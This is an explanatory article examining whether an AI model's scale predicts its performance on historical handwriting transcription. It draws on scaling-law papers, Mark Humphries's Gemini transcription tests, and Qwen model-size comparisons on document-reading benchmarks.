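# Predicting an AI Model's Performance on a Specific Task from Its Scale Alone

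## The claim, and the measures needed to test it

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates the scale of an AI model to how well it predicts text. In October 2025 Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University, applied the idea to transcribing old handwriting. Errors had fallen by a similar proportion with each new generation of models, and he concluded in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?* that one should be able to predict performance on tasks like this "just by knowing the size of the model alone".

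The claim relates a model's size to its performance, and both terms need defining. "Size" can mean the number of adjustable values inside a model or, more loosely, everything a developer puts into training it. A historian would measure performance by the wrong letters and words on a page, but the best-known scaling laws describe loss, a measure of how well a model guesses the next piece of a text.

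### Parameters, tokens and compute

A large language model processes text as tokens, short chunks that average about three quarters of a word (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024, *Unlocking the Archives*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in that computation. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

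"Model size" strictly means the parameter count, but papers differ on which parameters to count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) excluded the parameters that convert tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) included the token-conversion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models create a bigger ambiguity because they use only some of their parameters on each token. Such a model can have more than a trillion parameters and still need relatively little arithmetic per token.

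Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, a short rule gives it closely:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a full count of operations for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

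"Scale" covers parameters, training data and training compute. Everything else about training belongs to the recipe: the mixture of data, the architecture, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and any later stages. Training on general data produces a base model, which continues text. Developers then post-train it, for example on instructions carried out well, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The classic scaling laws describe base models that handle only text, but the commercial models that historians use for transcription have been post-trained and also accept images.

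### Loss

For a single token, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The loss is the average of these penalties over a large body of text the model has not seen. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

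### Character and word error rates

Transcription has its own measures. To compute the character error rate (CER), one aligns the model's output with a correct reference text, counts the fewest edits that would reconcile the two, and divides by the length of the reference:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the reference

The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

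Suppose a clerk wrote "Paid Richard Derby 339 dollars" and a model returned "Paid Richard Darby 331 Dollars". The reference has 30 characters, counting spaces, and five words. Three characters are wrong, so the CER is 3/30, or 10%. They are in three different words, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%. A single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong, so the WER is usually well above the CER. Humphries and colleagues put the normal ratio at three to four times.

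These are strict rates, which count every difference. A modified rate excludes differences in capitalization and punctuation. Ignoring the capital D in "Dollars" lowers the example's CER to 2/30 (6.7%) and its WER to 2/5 (40%). In their 2024 tests, Humphries and colleagues also excluded corrected spellings from the modified measure, such as "employed" for a writer's "employ'd". Strict and modified scores for the same page can differ a good deal, so a comparison between models must use the same type of score for every model.

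The two errors that remain in the example are in a surname and a sum of money. Those are the details a historian most needs, but the CER gives them the same weight as an error in "the". *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) notes that insertions can push either rate above 100%. If the page has only "hello" and the model returns "hello world", the model has added six characters to a five-character reference, so the CER is 120%.

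Scoring software can also make results differ. Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, note that a computer can store the letter Å either as one unit or as an A followed by a separate ring, so two programs can count different numbers of characters in the same line. Programs also divide text into words in different ways. Moe and Roald cite earlier work showing that CER and WER values from different tools are not directly comparable. A series of scores across model generations is therefore most useful when the same people used the same documents and scoring program each time.

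### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in each component of scale, as long as the other components were not limiting it. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5% whatever the starting size. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on the loss within a wide range.

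Kaplan and colleagues concluded from these fits that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question with more than 400 training runs and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the parameter adjustments are as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and so made extra data look less valuable. The newer result works out to roughly 20 tokens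 per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on between one and two.

To summarize their runs, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These are all estimates and have fitting errors.

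For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding these to E, which is 1.69, gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

Those are the dimensions of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusion. The table compares it with Gopher and a hypothetical third model. The third model has the parameter and token counts that *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports for Meta's Llama 3 70B, with the 2022 formula applied as if Meta had used DeepMind's recipe.

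| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Hypothetical, with Llama 3 70B's counts | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 1.86 |

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but a higher predicted loss. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two models' compute budgets as equal, though the short rule puts Gopher's slightly lower. The first and third rows have identical parameter counts but different losses. Adding parameters can make up for limited data only to a point. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula's predicted loss stays above 1.85 however large the model is.

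Actual scores followed the same pattern. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because DeepMind also changed the optimizer, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the proportions of the data mixture. Still, it directly shows a smaller model beating one four times its size. The average is only a loose guide to any particular task, however. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

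The formula predicts a model's loss on text, which is the same number whether the model is then used for college mathematics or for reading handwriting. Converting a loss of 1.94 into a character error rate would take a second relation, which the formula does not supply. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to investigate whether a lower loss translates into better results on relevant language tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe the laws for loss as well established but find little consensus on how to predict task scores. They note that early attempts to predict these scores directly from parameters, data or compute often found a noisy relationship.

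The constants also depend on how the models were trained. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of theirs depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. The general pattern varies less between datasets. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web dataset and on computer code, they again found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work, cites research in which higher-quality data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Anyone who puts a new model's dimensions into the 2022 formula is assuming that its developer trained it much as DeepMind trained its models.

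### Three readings of the claim

Humphries's sentence can bear at least three meanings, and different evidence bears on each.

- Reading (a): the parameter count alone predicts the score.
- Reading (b): training compute predicts the score when the recipe is fixed.
- Reading (c): each new generation of models brings a regular gain.

Reading (a) is the literal one, and Humphries does describe scaling as making models larger. For loss, it would hold if every developer used the same recipe and the same number of tokens per parameter, because parameter count would then determine the amount of data, the compute and the loss. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers now train small models for far longer because smaller models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion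 tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. The research model OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion, or about 350 per parameter. Because ratios range from about one to several hundred, parameter count alone is a poor guide even to how much training a model has had.

Training recipes vary too. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful pruning and selection of training data. However, OLMo 3 came last, at 78.1%, in the chapter's chart of scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. Even so, if reading (a) were right, a parameter gap that large ought to show on every test.

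The 2020 and 2022 experiments support a claim close to reading (b), but with loss in place of the score and with compute split sensibly between parameters and tokens. Testing it properly requires a model family, a set of models from one developer that share most of a recipe and differ mainly in size. It is still unclear how much of the regularity in loss carries over to performance on a specific task.

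Humphries observed errors falling by similar proportions over a run of releases, which fits reading (c). In a follow-up article, *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, he called the latest result "entirely predictable" and told historians in other fields to expect similar, though uneven, progress on their own documents. This kind of forecast needs only past scores and a count of releases. It could succeed even if readings (a) and (b) both failed, because a new generation usually changes the recipe along with the scale, and either could produce the gain. In his October article, Humphries attributes much of the earlier improvement to better image processing and better training data. A steady series of gains is therefore good evidence for reading (c) but weak evidence for reading (a).

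Reading (a) is also hard to check on the leading models because outsiders seldom know how large they are. When Humphries made his claim, Google had not even announced the model he was testing. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI stopped disclosing these details with GPT-4, whose technical report withheld the parameter count and training compute that a paper like GPT-3's would have given. Stanford HAI found that by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) lists model size among the basic facts that many companies withhold.

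Compute is hardly better documented. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found that training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because of new indicators and new companies, but also because some disclosure got worse. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed a compute figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave none in 2025.

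Outsiders can at least estimate compute. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Stanford HAI uses, estimates it from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the architecture and the amount of data. If it has neither set of details, it may infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark results with those of models whose compute is known. Estimates based on benchmark results can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because they already depend on the scores.

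## Handwriting transcription across model generations

Humphries and the historian Lianne Leddy had been running a set of 50 handwritten documents through successive models since 2024. Humphries did not know how large any of Google's models were.

### The documents and the procedure

Humphries and colleagues assembled the set to resemble the material historians work with. Its fifty pages contain letters, memoranda, diary entries and legal documents in 33 hands, all in English, dating from 1761 to 1827 and mostly about the North American fur trade. Thirteen pages are scans of black-and-white microfilm, and 11 are photographs from a phone or similar device. Six images are somewhat blurry, and eight were taken in a badly lit room. The reference text had 9,911 words in 2024 and just over 10,000 in later reports, so either the text or the counting method has changed slightly.

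The researchers took particular care to avoid contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. They first tried well-known online collections from McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to transcribe nearly every page and returned "recitation" as the stop reason. According to Google's documentation, this safeguard keeps the model from reproducing its training data. Error rates on these pages were several standard deviations lower than on the final set.

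Humphries and colleagues therefore switched to images from their own earlier research that, as far as they knew, had never been online. They kept these images private and used commercial interfaces whose terms bar the companies from training on submitted material. One page, a Montreal notary's record, still triggered the recitation check about one time in 30. They traced this to a website with similar notarial records, which shared some legal formulas with the page but did not reproduce it.

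These precautions make it unlikely that memorization explains the later gains, though Humphries says he cannot be sure because the companies do not publish their training data. Keeping the test private also means that other researchers cannot rerun it or check the reference text.

Humphries describes the main test of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*. The team ran all 50 documents through the model ten times, about 100,000 words in total. They set the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to zero, and chose the highest image resolution and the lowest "thinking" level. Before scoring, they removed extra spaces, underlining and superscripts and straightened all quotation marks.

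A model's output varies very little across ten runs on the same pages. In the 2024 tests, which also used ten runs, the standard deviation for each language model was at most 0.4 percentage points. Repeated runs don't measure how much the score would change with 50 different documents, which is probably the larger uncertainty.

The prompt stayed almost the same throughout. Its instructions were to work through the page character by character, keep the original spelling, grammar and punctuation, and put marginal notes where the writer wanted them. In October 2025 Humphries wrote that he would have liked to change these instructions but needed to keep them consistent. The November version still added capitalization to the list of things to preserve, along with an instruction to leave out archival stamps and document references. Strict scoring penalizes every wrong capital, so the new wording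 alone may have lowered the strict error rates.

The modified measure also changed. In 2024 it did not count corrected spellings as errors, but by 2026 the researchers were counting "Moose" as an error where the writer had put "Mooss". The modified scores from 2024 therefore look slightly better than they would under the later rule.

### The published scores

The table gives the team's published error rates for this set. The 2024 figures come from Humphries and colleagues, and those for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*. The rows for November 2025 come from the main test. Humphries gave the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line. Transkribus, the handwriting-recognition program most popular with historians, is a specialized baseline.

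| Model | Reported | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus (Titan model) | 2024 | 8.0% | 19.7% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 11.0% | 23.0% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 7.3% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 8.5% | 18.8% | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 4% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
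| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | November 2025 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| OpenAI model (unnamed) | November 2025 | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.30% | 5.59% | 0.85% | 1.91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 2.99% | 6.92% | 1.28% | 2.58% |

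GPT-4 appears without numbers because Humphries says only that Gemini 1.5 Pro was about 50–70% better. Given Gemini 1.5 Pro's strict WER of 18.8%, GPT-4's would be between 38% and 63%, a range too wide to be of much use for measuring a trend.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has two sets of modified scores. In a comment on an earlier article, Humphries gave a CER of 2.63% and a WER of 4.89%, excluding punctuation and capitalization. The October article gives 2% and 4% for what seems to be the same measure. Rounding to whole numbers would have given 3% and 5%, so Humphries may have dropped the decimals or tested a different version of the model. The 11% WER also reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the strict score, so it does not conflict with either modified figure.

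No error rates on this set appear to be public for Gemini 4, GPT-6 or the Claude 5 models. The closest evidence comes from a different task. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra corrected an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook against 353 images, using the sums in the accounts to find mistakes. Humphries judged the result more thorough than those of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 on the same job, but gave no error rates. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 96.80 on a newspaper task in RISE, a University of Basel benchmark for humanities documents, but that material is printed rather than handwritten.

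### The gain from one generation to the next

According to Humphries, each new generation of models made about 50–70% fewer errors than the one before. The next table shows the reduction for each step, calculated from the published scores. A minus sign means that the error rate rose.

| Step | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro | 53% | 41% | 70% | 64% |
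| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | 58% | 60% | 66% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | −38% | −26% | −23% | −44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 | −43% | 2% | −31% | −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5 | 59% | 42% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-4o to OpenAI's 2025 model | −53% | −2% | −32% | −14% |

The first two rows fit his description well. Seven of the eight figures lie between 50% and 70%, and the exception, 41%, is not far below. With the alternative scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the modified gains shift slightly, to 61% and 56% for the earlier step and 74% and 73% for the later one. Because of rounding, a published CER of 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, so the later step's gain in modified CER could be anywhere from 54% to 72%. The data are consistent with a steady rate of improvement but are too coarse to establish one.

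Humphries made his claim before most of this evidence for Gemini 3 Pro existed. In October Google was testing an unannounced model on its AI Studio website by occasionally showing some users two answers and asking which was better. Humphries had to resubmit a page sometimes 30 times or more before he got such a choice, and he finished only five documents, about 1,000 words in all. The model scored a strict CER of 1.7% and WER of 6.5%, and a modified CER of 0.56% and WER of 1.22%, or about a dozen wrong words. He had picked the hardest documents, however, so the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all 50 probably understated the improvement. The full test a month later gave a similar modified WER of 1.33%, which counts in his favour.

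The other rows are much less regular. Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse than Gemini 3 Pro on all four measures. It was arguably a minor update rather than a new generation, and Humphries ran it at a slightly higher temperature (0.3). But excluding it for these reasons would make the forecast depend on which releases count, and that would have to be decided before seeing the scores. Humphries considers such setbacks common, because a change that improves one ability can harm another. He found that Claude Opus 4.7 was significantly better than 4.6 and that 4.8 was worse again.

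Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 had a higher CER than Sonnet 3.5 under both scoring rules, though its strict WER was marginally lower. Opus 4.5 did much better, but it belongs to Anthropic's most expensive line rather than the mid-priced Sonnet line, so it was probably a larger model as well as a newer one. OpenAI's November 2025 model was no better than GPT-4o on any measure. The harsher spelling rule may explain part of the rise in its modified error rates, but it cannot explain the strict error rates, which the new instruction about capitals should, if anything, have lowered.

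Scattered misreadings make the word error rate (WER) several times the character error rate (CER), but when a model leaves out or misplaces a whole passage, both rates rise by about the same amount. The ratio of strict WER to strict CER was 2.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.1 for GPT-4o, but only 1.4 for the newer OpenAI model. This suggests that the newer model's errors came more from missing, added or misplaced passages than from misread letters. If so, a good part of its score reflects how it handles page layout or follows instructions, which may have little to do with scale.

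Humphries's original series also switches developers. It starts with OpenAI's GPT-4 and continues with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, skipping Gemini 2.0. A series that continued with OpenAI's models after GPT-4o would have shown no gain by late 2025. The original series mainly follows one successful product line, Gemini, and doesn't always use the best model of the time, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

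### General models and the "bitter lesson"

Still, the Gemini results are impressive. To adapt Transkribus to a particular writer, a user must first perfectly transcribe at least 75 pages of that person's handwriting. Humphries puts the character error rate (CER) of the resulting models at around 3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose system, reached 1.67% on 33 writers' handwriting without any sample transcriptions. The same historians had seen two large improvements in a row using nearly the same documents and prompt. Two such gains would be surprising if handwriting were a niche skill that developers had to add manually.

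Humphries explains them with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge of a problem into their systems, and more general methods had outperformed those systems as computing power grew. Handwriting recognition seems to fit this pattern. For decades specialists divided the task into stages, such as finding the lines on a page and then recognizing the characters, and trained separate systems for it. A general model has now outperformed those systems on this set.

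But the lesson is about which kind of method eventually performs best. It gives no rate of improvement, so a historian cannot use it to predict whether the next model will make 60% fewer errors or 10% fewer. It also cannot explain the large differences among general models, all of which rely on enormous amounts of computation.

It is also unclear how general Gemini's training was. No user tuned it on this handwriting, but Humphries wrote in 2026 that Google DeepMind had targeted handwriting and that this was why its models led. He still attributes the broader improvement to scale, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also improved as they grew. If Google did give handwriting special attention, though, the Gemini scores reflect both that effort and any growth in the models, and the scores alone cannot show how much each contributed.

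### Differences that size does not explain

In November 2025 the OpenAI model's strict CER was ten times that of Gemini 3 Pro (16.81% against 1.67%), and its modified CER was 17 times as high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that same week, made about two and a half times as many character errors as Gemini under strict scoring. If parameter count alone explained these differences, the OpenAI model would have to be much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody outside the companies can rule out. But the tenfold gap between developers at a single date was larger than the fivefold reduction in strict CER from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

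Gemini 3.5 Flash presents a similar problem. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four measures, with a strict WER of 6.92% against 11%, although it belongs to the cheaper line. Cheaper models are usually smaller, but Google has not published the size of either model. If 3.5 Flash is smaller, improvements other than size more than made up for the difference.

Gemini 3 Pro provides the clearest evidence against reading (a), on which the parameter count alone predicts the score. Like other reasoning models, it can generate extra text, called thinking, before its final answer, and users can limit how much. Humphries found little difference in transcription between the low and high settings, but scores were up to 75% better with the limit at its minimum of 128 tokens. He reports that minimal thinking also worked best for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

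Elsewhere, the article uses "better" to mean a lower error rate. If it means the same here, a 75% difference implies that the wrong setting could produce up to four times as many errors. A typical generation's gain of 65% cuts errors by a factor of just under three, so one menu setting could matter more than a whole generation, even with the same parameters. Four times Gemini 3 Pro's strict CER would be 6.7%, which is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4%. However, 75% is the largest difference the article reports, and other measures may have changed less.

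The cause is uncertain. Humphries tried a trick picture of a clock and found that Gemini gave the right time in 95% of attempts with thinking set to low, but almost always failed with it set to high. The summaries of its intermediate text usually contained the right answer near the start, followed by revisions that confused the two hands. He suspects something similar happens with handwriting, where the model may reconsider a correct but odd spelling and replace it with a more ordinary one.

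The team chose Gemini 3 Pro's settings because they gave the best results on these documents, so its published score is the best of several configurations. If the team searched less thoroughly for the best settings on earlier models, some of the apparent gain between generations comes from the search. A forecast for a future model would have to specify its settings as well as its size.

### The sugar-loaf entry

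The October article also reported that Humphries gave the unannounced Gemini model a page from a 1758 daybook kept by a merchant in Albany, New York. One line recorded a loaf of sugar, the figures "145", a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The model transcribed "145" as "14 lb 5 oz". This matches the arithmetic, since a total of 229 pence at 16 pence a pound gives 14.3125 pounds, or 14 pounds and 5 ounces. Humphries took this as a sign that the model could reason about the document, and suggested that such reasoning might emerge from scale. He saw the result once, and could not get the test model to appear again for that page in hundreds of further attempts.

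In *The Sugar Loaf Test* (2025), he recounts trying again when he gained access to Gemini 3 Pro. Under the original prompt, the model almost always wrote "14 5". This was the better transcription because the instructions were to copy the text exactly, so the units added earlier were strictly an error. He then used a new prompt to ask for interpretation and standard units. With thinking set to high, the model found the correct weight in all 20 attempts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 could not read the page well enough to attempt the task properly.

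Humphries and Leddy also wrote out a ledger in an invented currency, with some quantities and prices missing, and gave it to each model 25 times. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than the others, but much of its lead came from reading the handwriting better. When GPT-5.1 received the same ledger as typed text, it worked out the currency and filled in five of the six missing items, though it still failed on the entry for a sugar loaf sold by weight, which Gemini always got right. These experiments make the original observation more credible as evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, but they are not evidence about the effect of size because they compare models of unknown size from different developers.

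### How much further the scores can fall

In 2026 Humphries tried to remove Gemini 3 Pro's remaining errors by comparing its output with that of other models, an experiment he describes in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*. If two models transcribe a word differently, at least one must be wrong, so he marked every word where Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7 differed from Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's transcription had 139 wrong words out of 10,060, not counting capitalization and punctuation. A person could find 106 of those errors, or 76%, by checking the 374 marked places, about 4% of the text.

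After correction, 33 wrong words remained. The modified WER fell from 1.33% to 0.33%, but the strict WER fell only from 4.42% to 3.53%. Capitals and punctuation accounted for the 3.2-percentage-point difference between the two corrected rates, which was about 90% of the remaining strict WER.

Strict scores therefore have much less room to improve than they seem to. A future model that read every word correctly but treated capitals and commas as Gemini 3 Pro does would have a strict WER of about 3.2%, only 28% lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. A forecast of another 50–70% improvement would be wrong, even though the model had perfected the part historians care about most. Many capitals and commas are ambiguous on the page, where a lowercase "s" may look just like a capital, so a model could reach zero only by matching the choices in the reference text.

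The 3.2 points are not a fixed limit. The gap between strict and modified WER was 7.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Models can get better at copying capitals and punctuation. But the sharp fall came in the first test whose prompt told the model to preserve capitalization, so that one added word may explain some of the gain in strict WER. The modified scores are less exposed to this problem, so they are the better basis for comparing generations.

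Even modified error rates will soon become hard to interpret. About a third of the 33 remaining errors involved page numbers or damaged words, and the disagreement was often over how to represent something illegible. Two more generations at Humphries's stated rate would reduce Gemini 3 Pro's modified WER to between 0.12% and 0.33%, or about 12 to 33 words in the whole set. A handful of debatable readings could then change a measured gain from 50% to 70%.

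## Model size in other tests of document reading

Humphries could not separate the effect of size from that of other changes between Google's releases. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish their models' sizes and often release one design in several sizes at once. Comparing the sizes of one design is a more direct test of reading (a), that the parameter count alone predicts the score. However, most of the available tests use modern printed pages, and many also score tables and formulas.

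### Several sizes of one family

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models accept images and text and range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, ran six sizes on the same tests of optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images of text into digital text. OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions about text in images, and CC-OCR has about 7,000 images in ten languages. OmniDocBench requires a model to turn whole pages into structured text. Its scores here measure error, so lower is better. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the table also gives the number of parameters active on each token.

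| Parameters | OCRBench v2, English | OCRBench v2, Chinese | CC-OCR | OmniDocBench error, English | OmniDocBench error, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 56.3 | 53.0 | 72.8 | 0.292 | 0.348 |
| 4 billion | 63.7 | 57.6 | 76.2 | 0.244 | 0.285 |
| 8 billion | 65.4 | 61.2 | 79.9 | 0.170 | 0.264 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 63.2 | 57.8 | 80.7 | 0.183 | 0.253 |
| 32 billion | 67.4 | 59.2 | 80.3 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
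| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 67.1 | 61.8 | 82.2 | 0.143 | 0.207 |

Up to 8 billion parameters, every increase in size improved results on every test. Above that size, the gains were smaller and less reliable. The 32-billion model did worse than the 8-billion model on the Chinese part of OCRBench v2, and the 30-billion mixture-of-experts model did worse than the 8-billion model on three of the five measures.

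Going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, an increase of almost 120 times, halved the English OmniDocBench error. That matches the low end of the 50–70% improvement Humphries reported for a single generation. At this rate, a 70% reduction would take about 3,000 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because OmniDocBench measures something different from a character error rate, but it makes parameters alone an unlikely explanation for the gains in handwriting.

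Bai and colleagues trained the lightweight models in this family partly on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. The small models therefore got some of their ability from larger ones, and the table may understate how much size contributes when each model learns independently.

Extended reasoning also affected the scores. Bai and colleagues released each size in a "thinking" version and an "instruct" version that answers directly. On the original OCRBench, the 2-billion-parameter instruct model scored 858 and the 32-billion-parameter thinking model scored 855. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, whose error on English OmniDocBench pages rose from 0.174 at the minimal reasoning setting to 0.356 at the high one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error likewise rose from 0.206 to 0.347 when it was allowed to think at length. This fits Humphries's finding that minimal thinking gave the best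 transcriptions.

Scores follow model size less regularly in Qwen3.5, a newer family. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, tested eight sizes on PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages. They had language models write the pages as web documents, which gave them an exact reference text and made the content less likely to be in any model's training data already. Each page comes in three versions: clean, digitally degraded and "real", meaning photographed or passed through a similar process. The overall score averages the scores for text, formulas and tables across all three versions.

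| Qwen3.5 parameters | Overall | Text | Tables | Points lost from clean to real pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 56.0 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 12.8 |
| 2 billion | 62.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 10.3 |
| 4 billion | 69.8 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 billion | 70.9 | 71.8 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| 27 billion | 69.6 | 75.1 | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| 35 billion (3 billion active) | 65.7 | 73.8 | 60.1 | 7.8 |
| 122 billion (10 billion active) | 74.1 | 75.8 | 80.6 | 6.3 |
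| 397 billion (17 billion active) | 66.7 | 74.5 | 62.4 | 6.4 |

The largest model has nearly 100 times as many parameters as the 4-billion-parameter model but a lower overall score, mostly because it does worse on tables. Reading text, the part of the test closest to transcription, improves more consistently with size. Text scores rise at every step up to 27 billion parameters and then level off at about 75. A forecast from size would have worked fairly well for text in the smaller models and badly for tables in the larger ones.

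Size also made the models more robust to poor images. The smallest model lost 12.8 points when photographs or similar copies replaced the clean pages, but the 27-billion-parameter model lost only 6.2. This matters for historians, who often work from such images.

Li and colleagues also tested three releases of Qwen with the same 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, scored 69.6, Qwen3.6, from April, scored 65.6, and Qwen3.8, from August, scored 77.6. The highest and lowest scores differed by 12 points, far more than the difference between the 4-billion and 27-billion versions of Qwen3.5. Reading (a) cannot explain this difference between releases.

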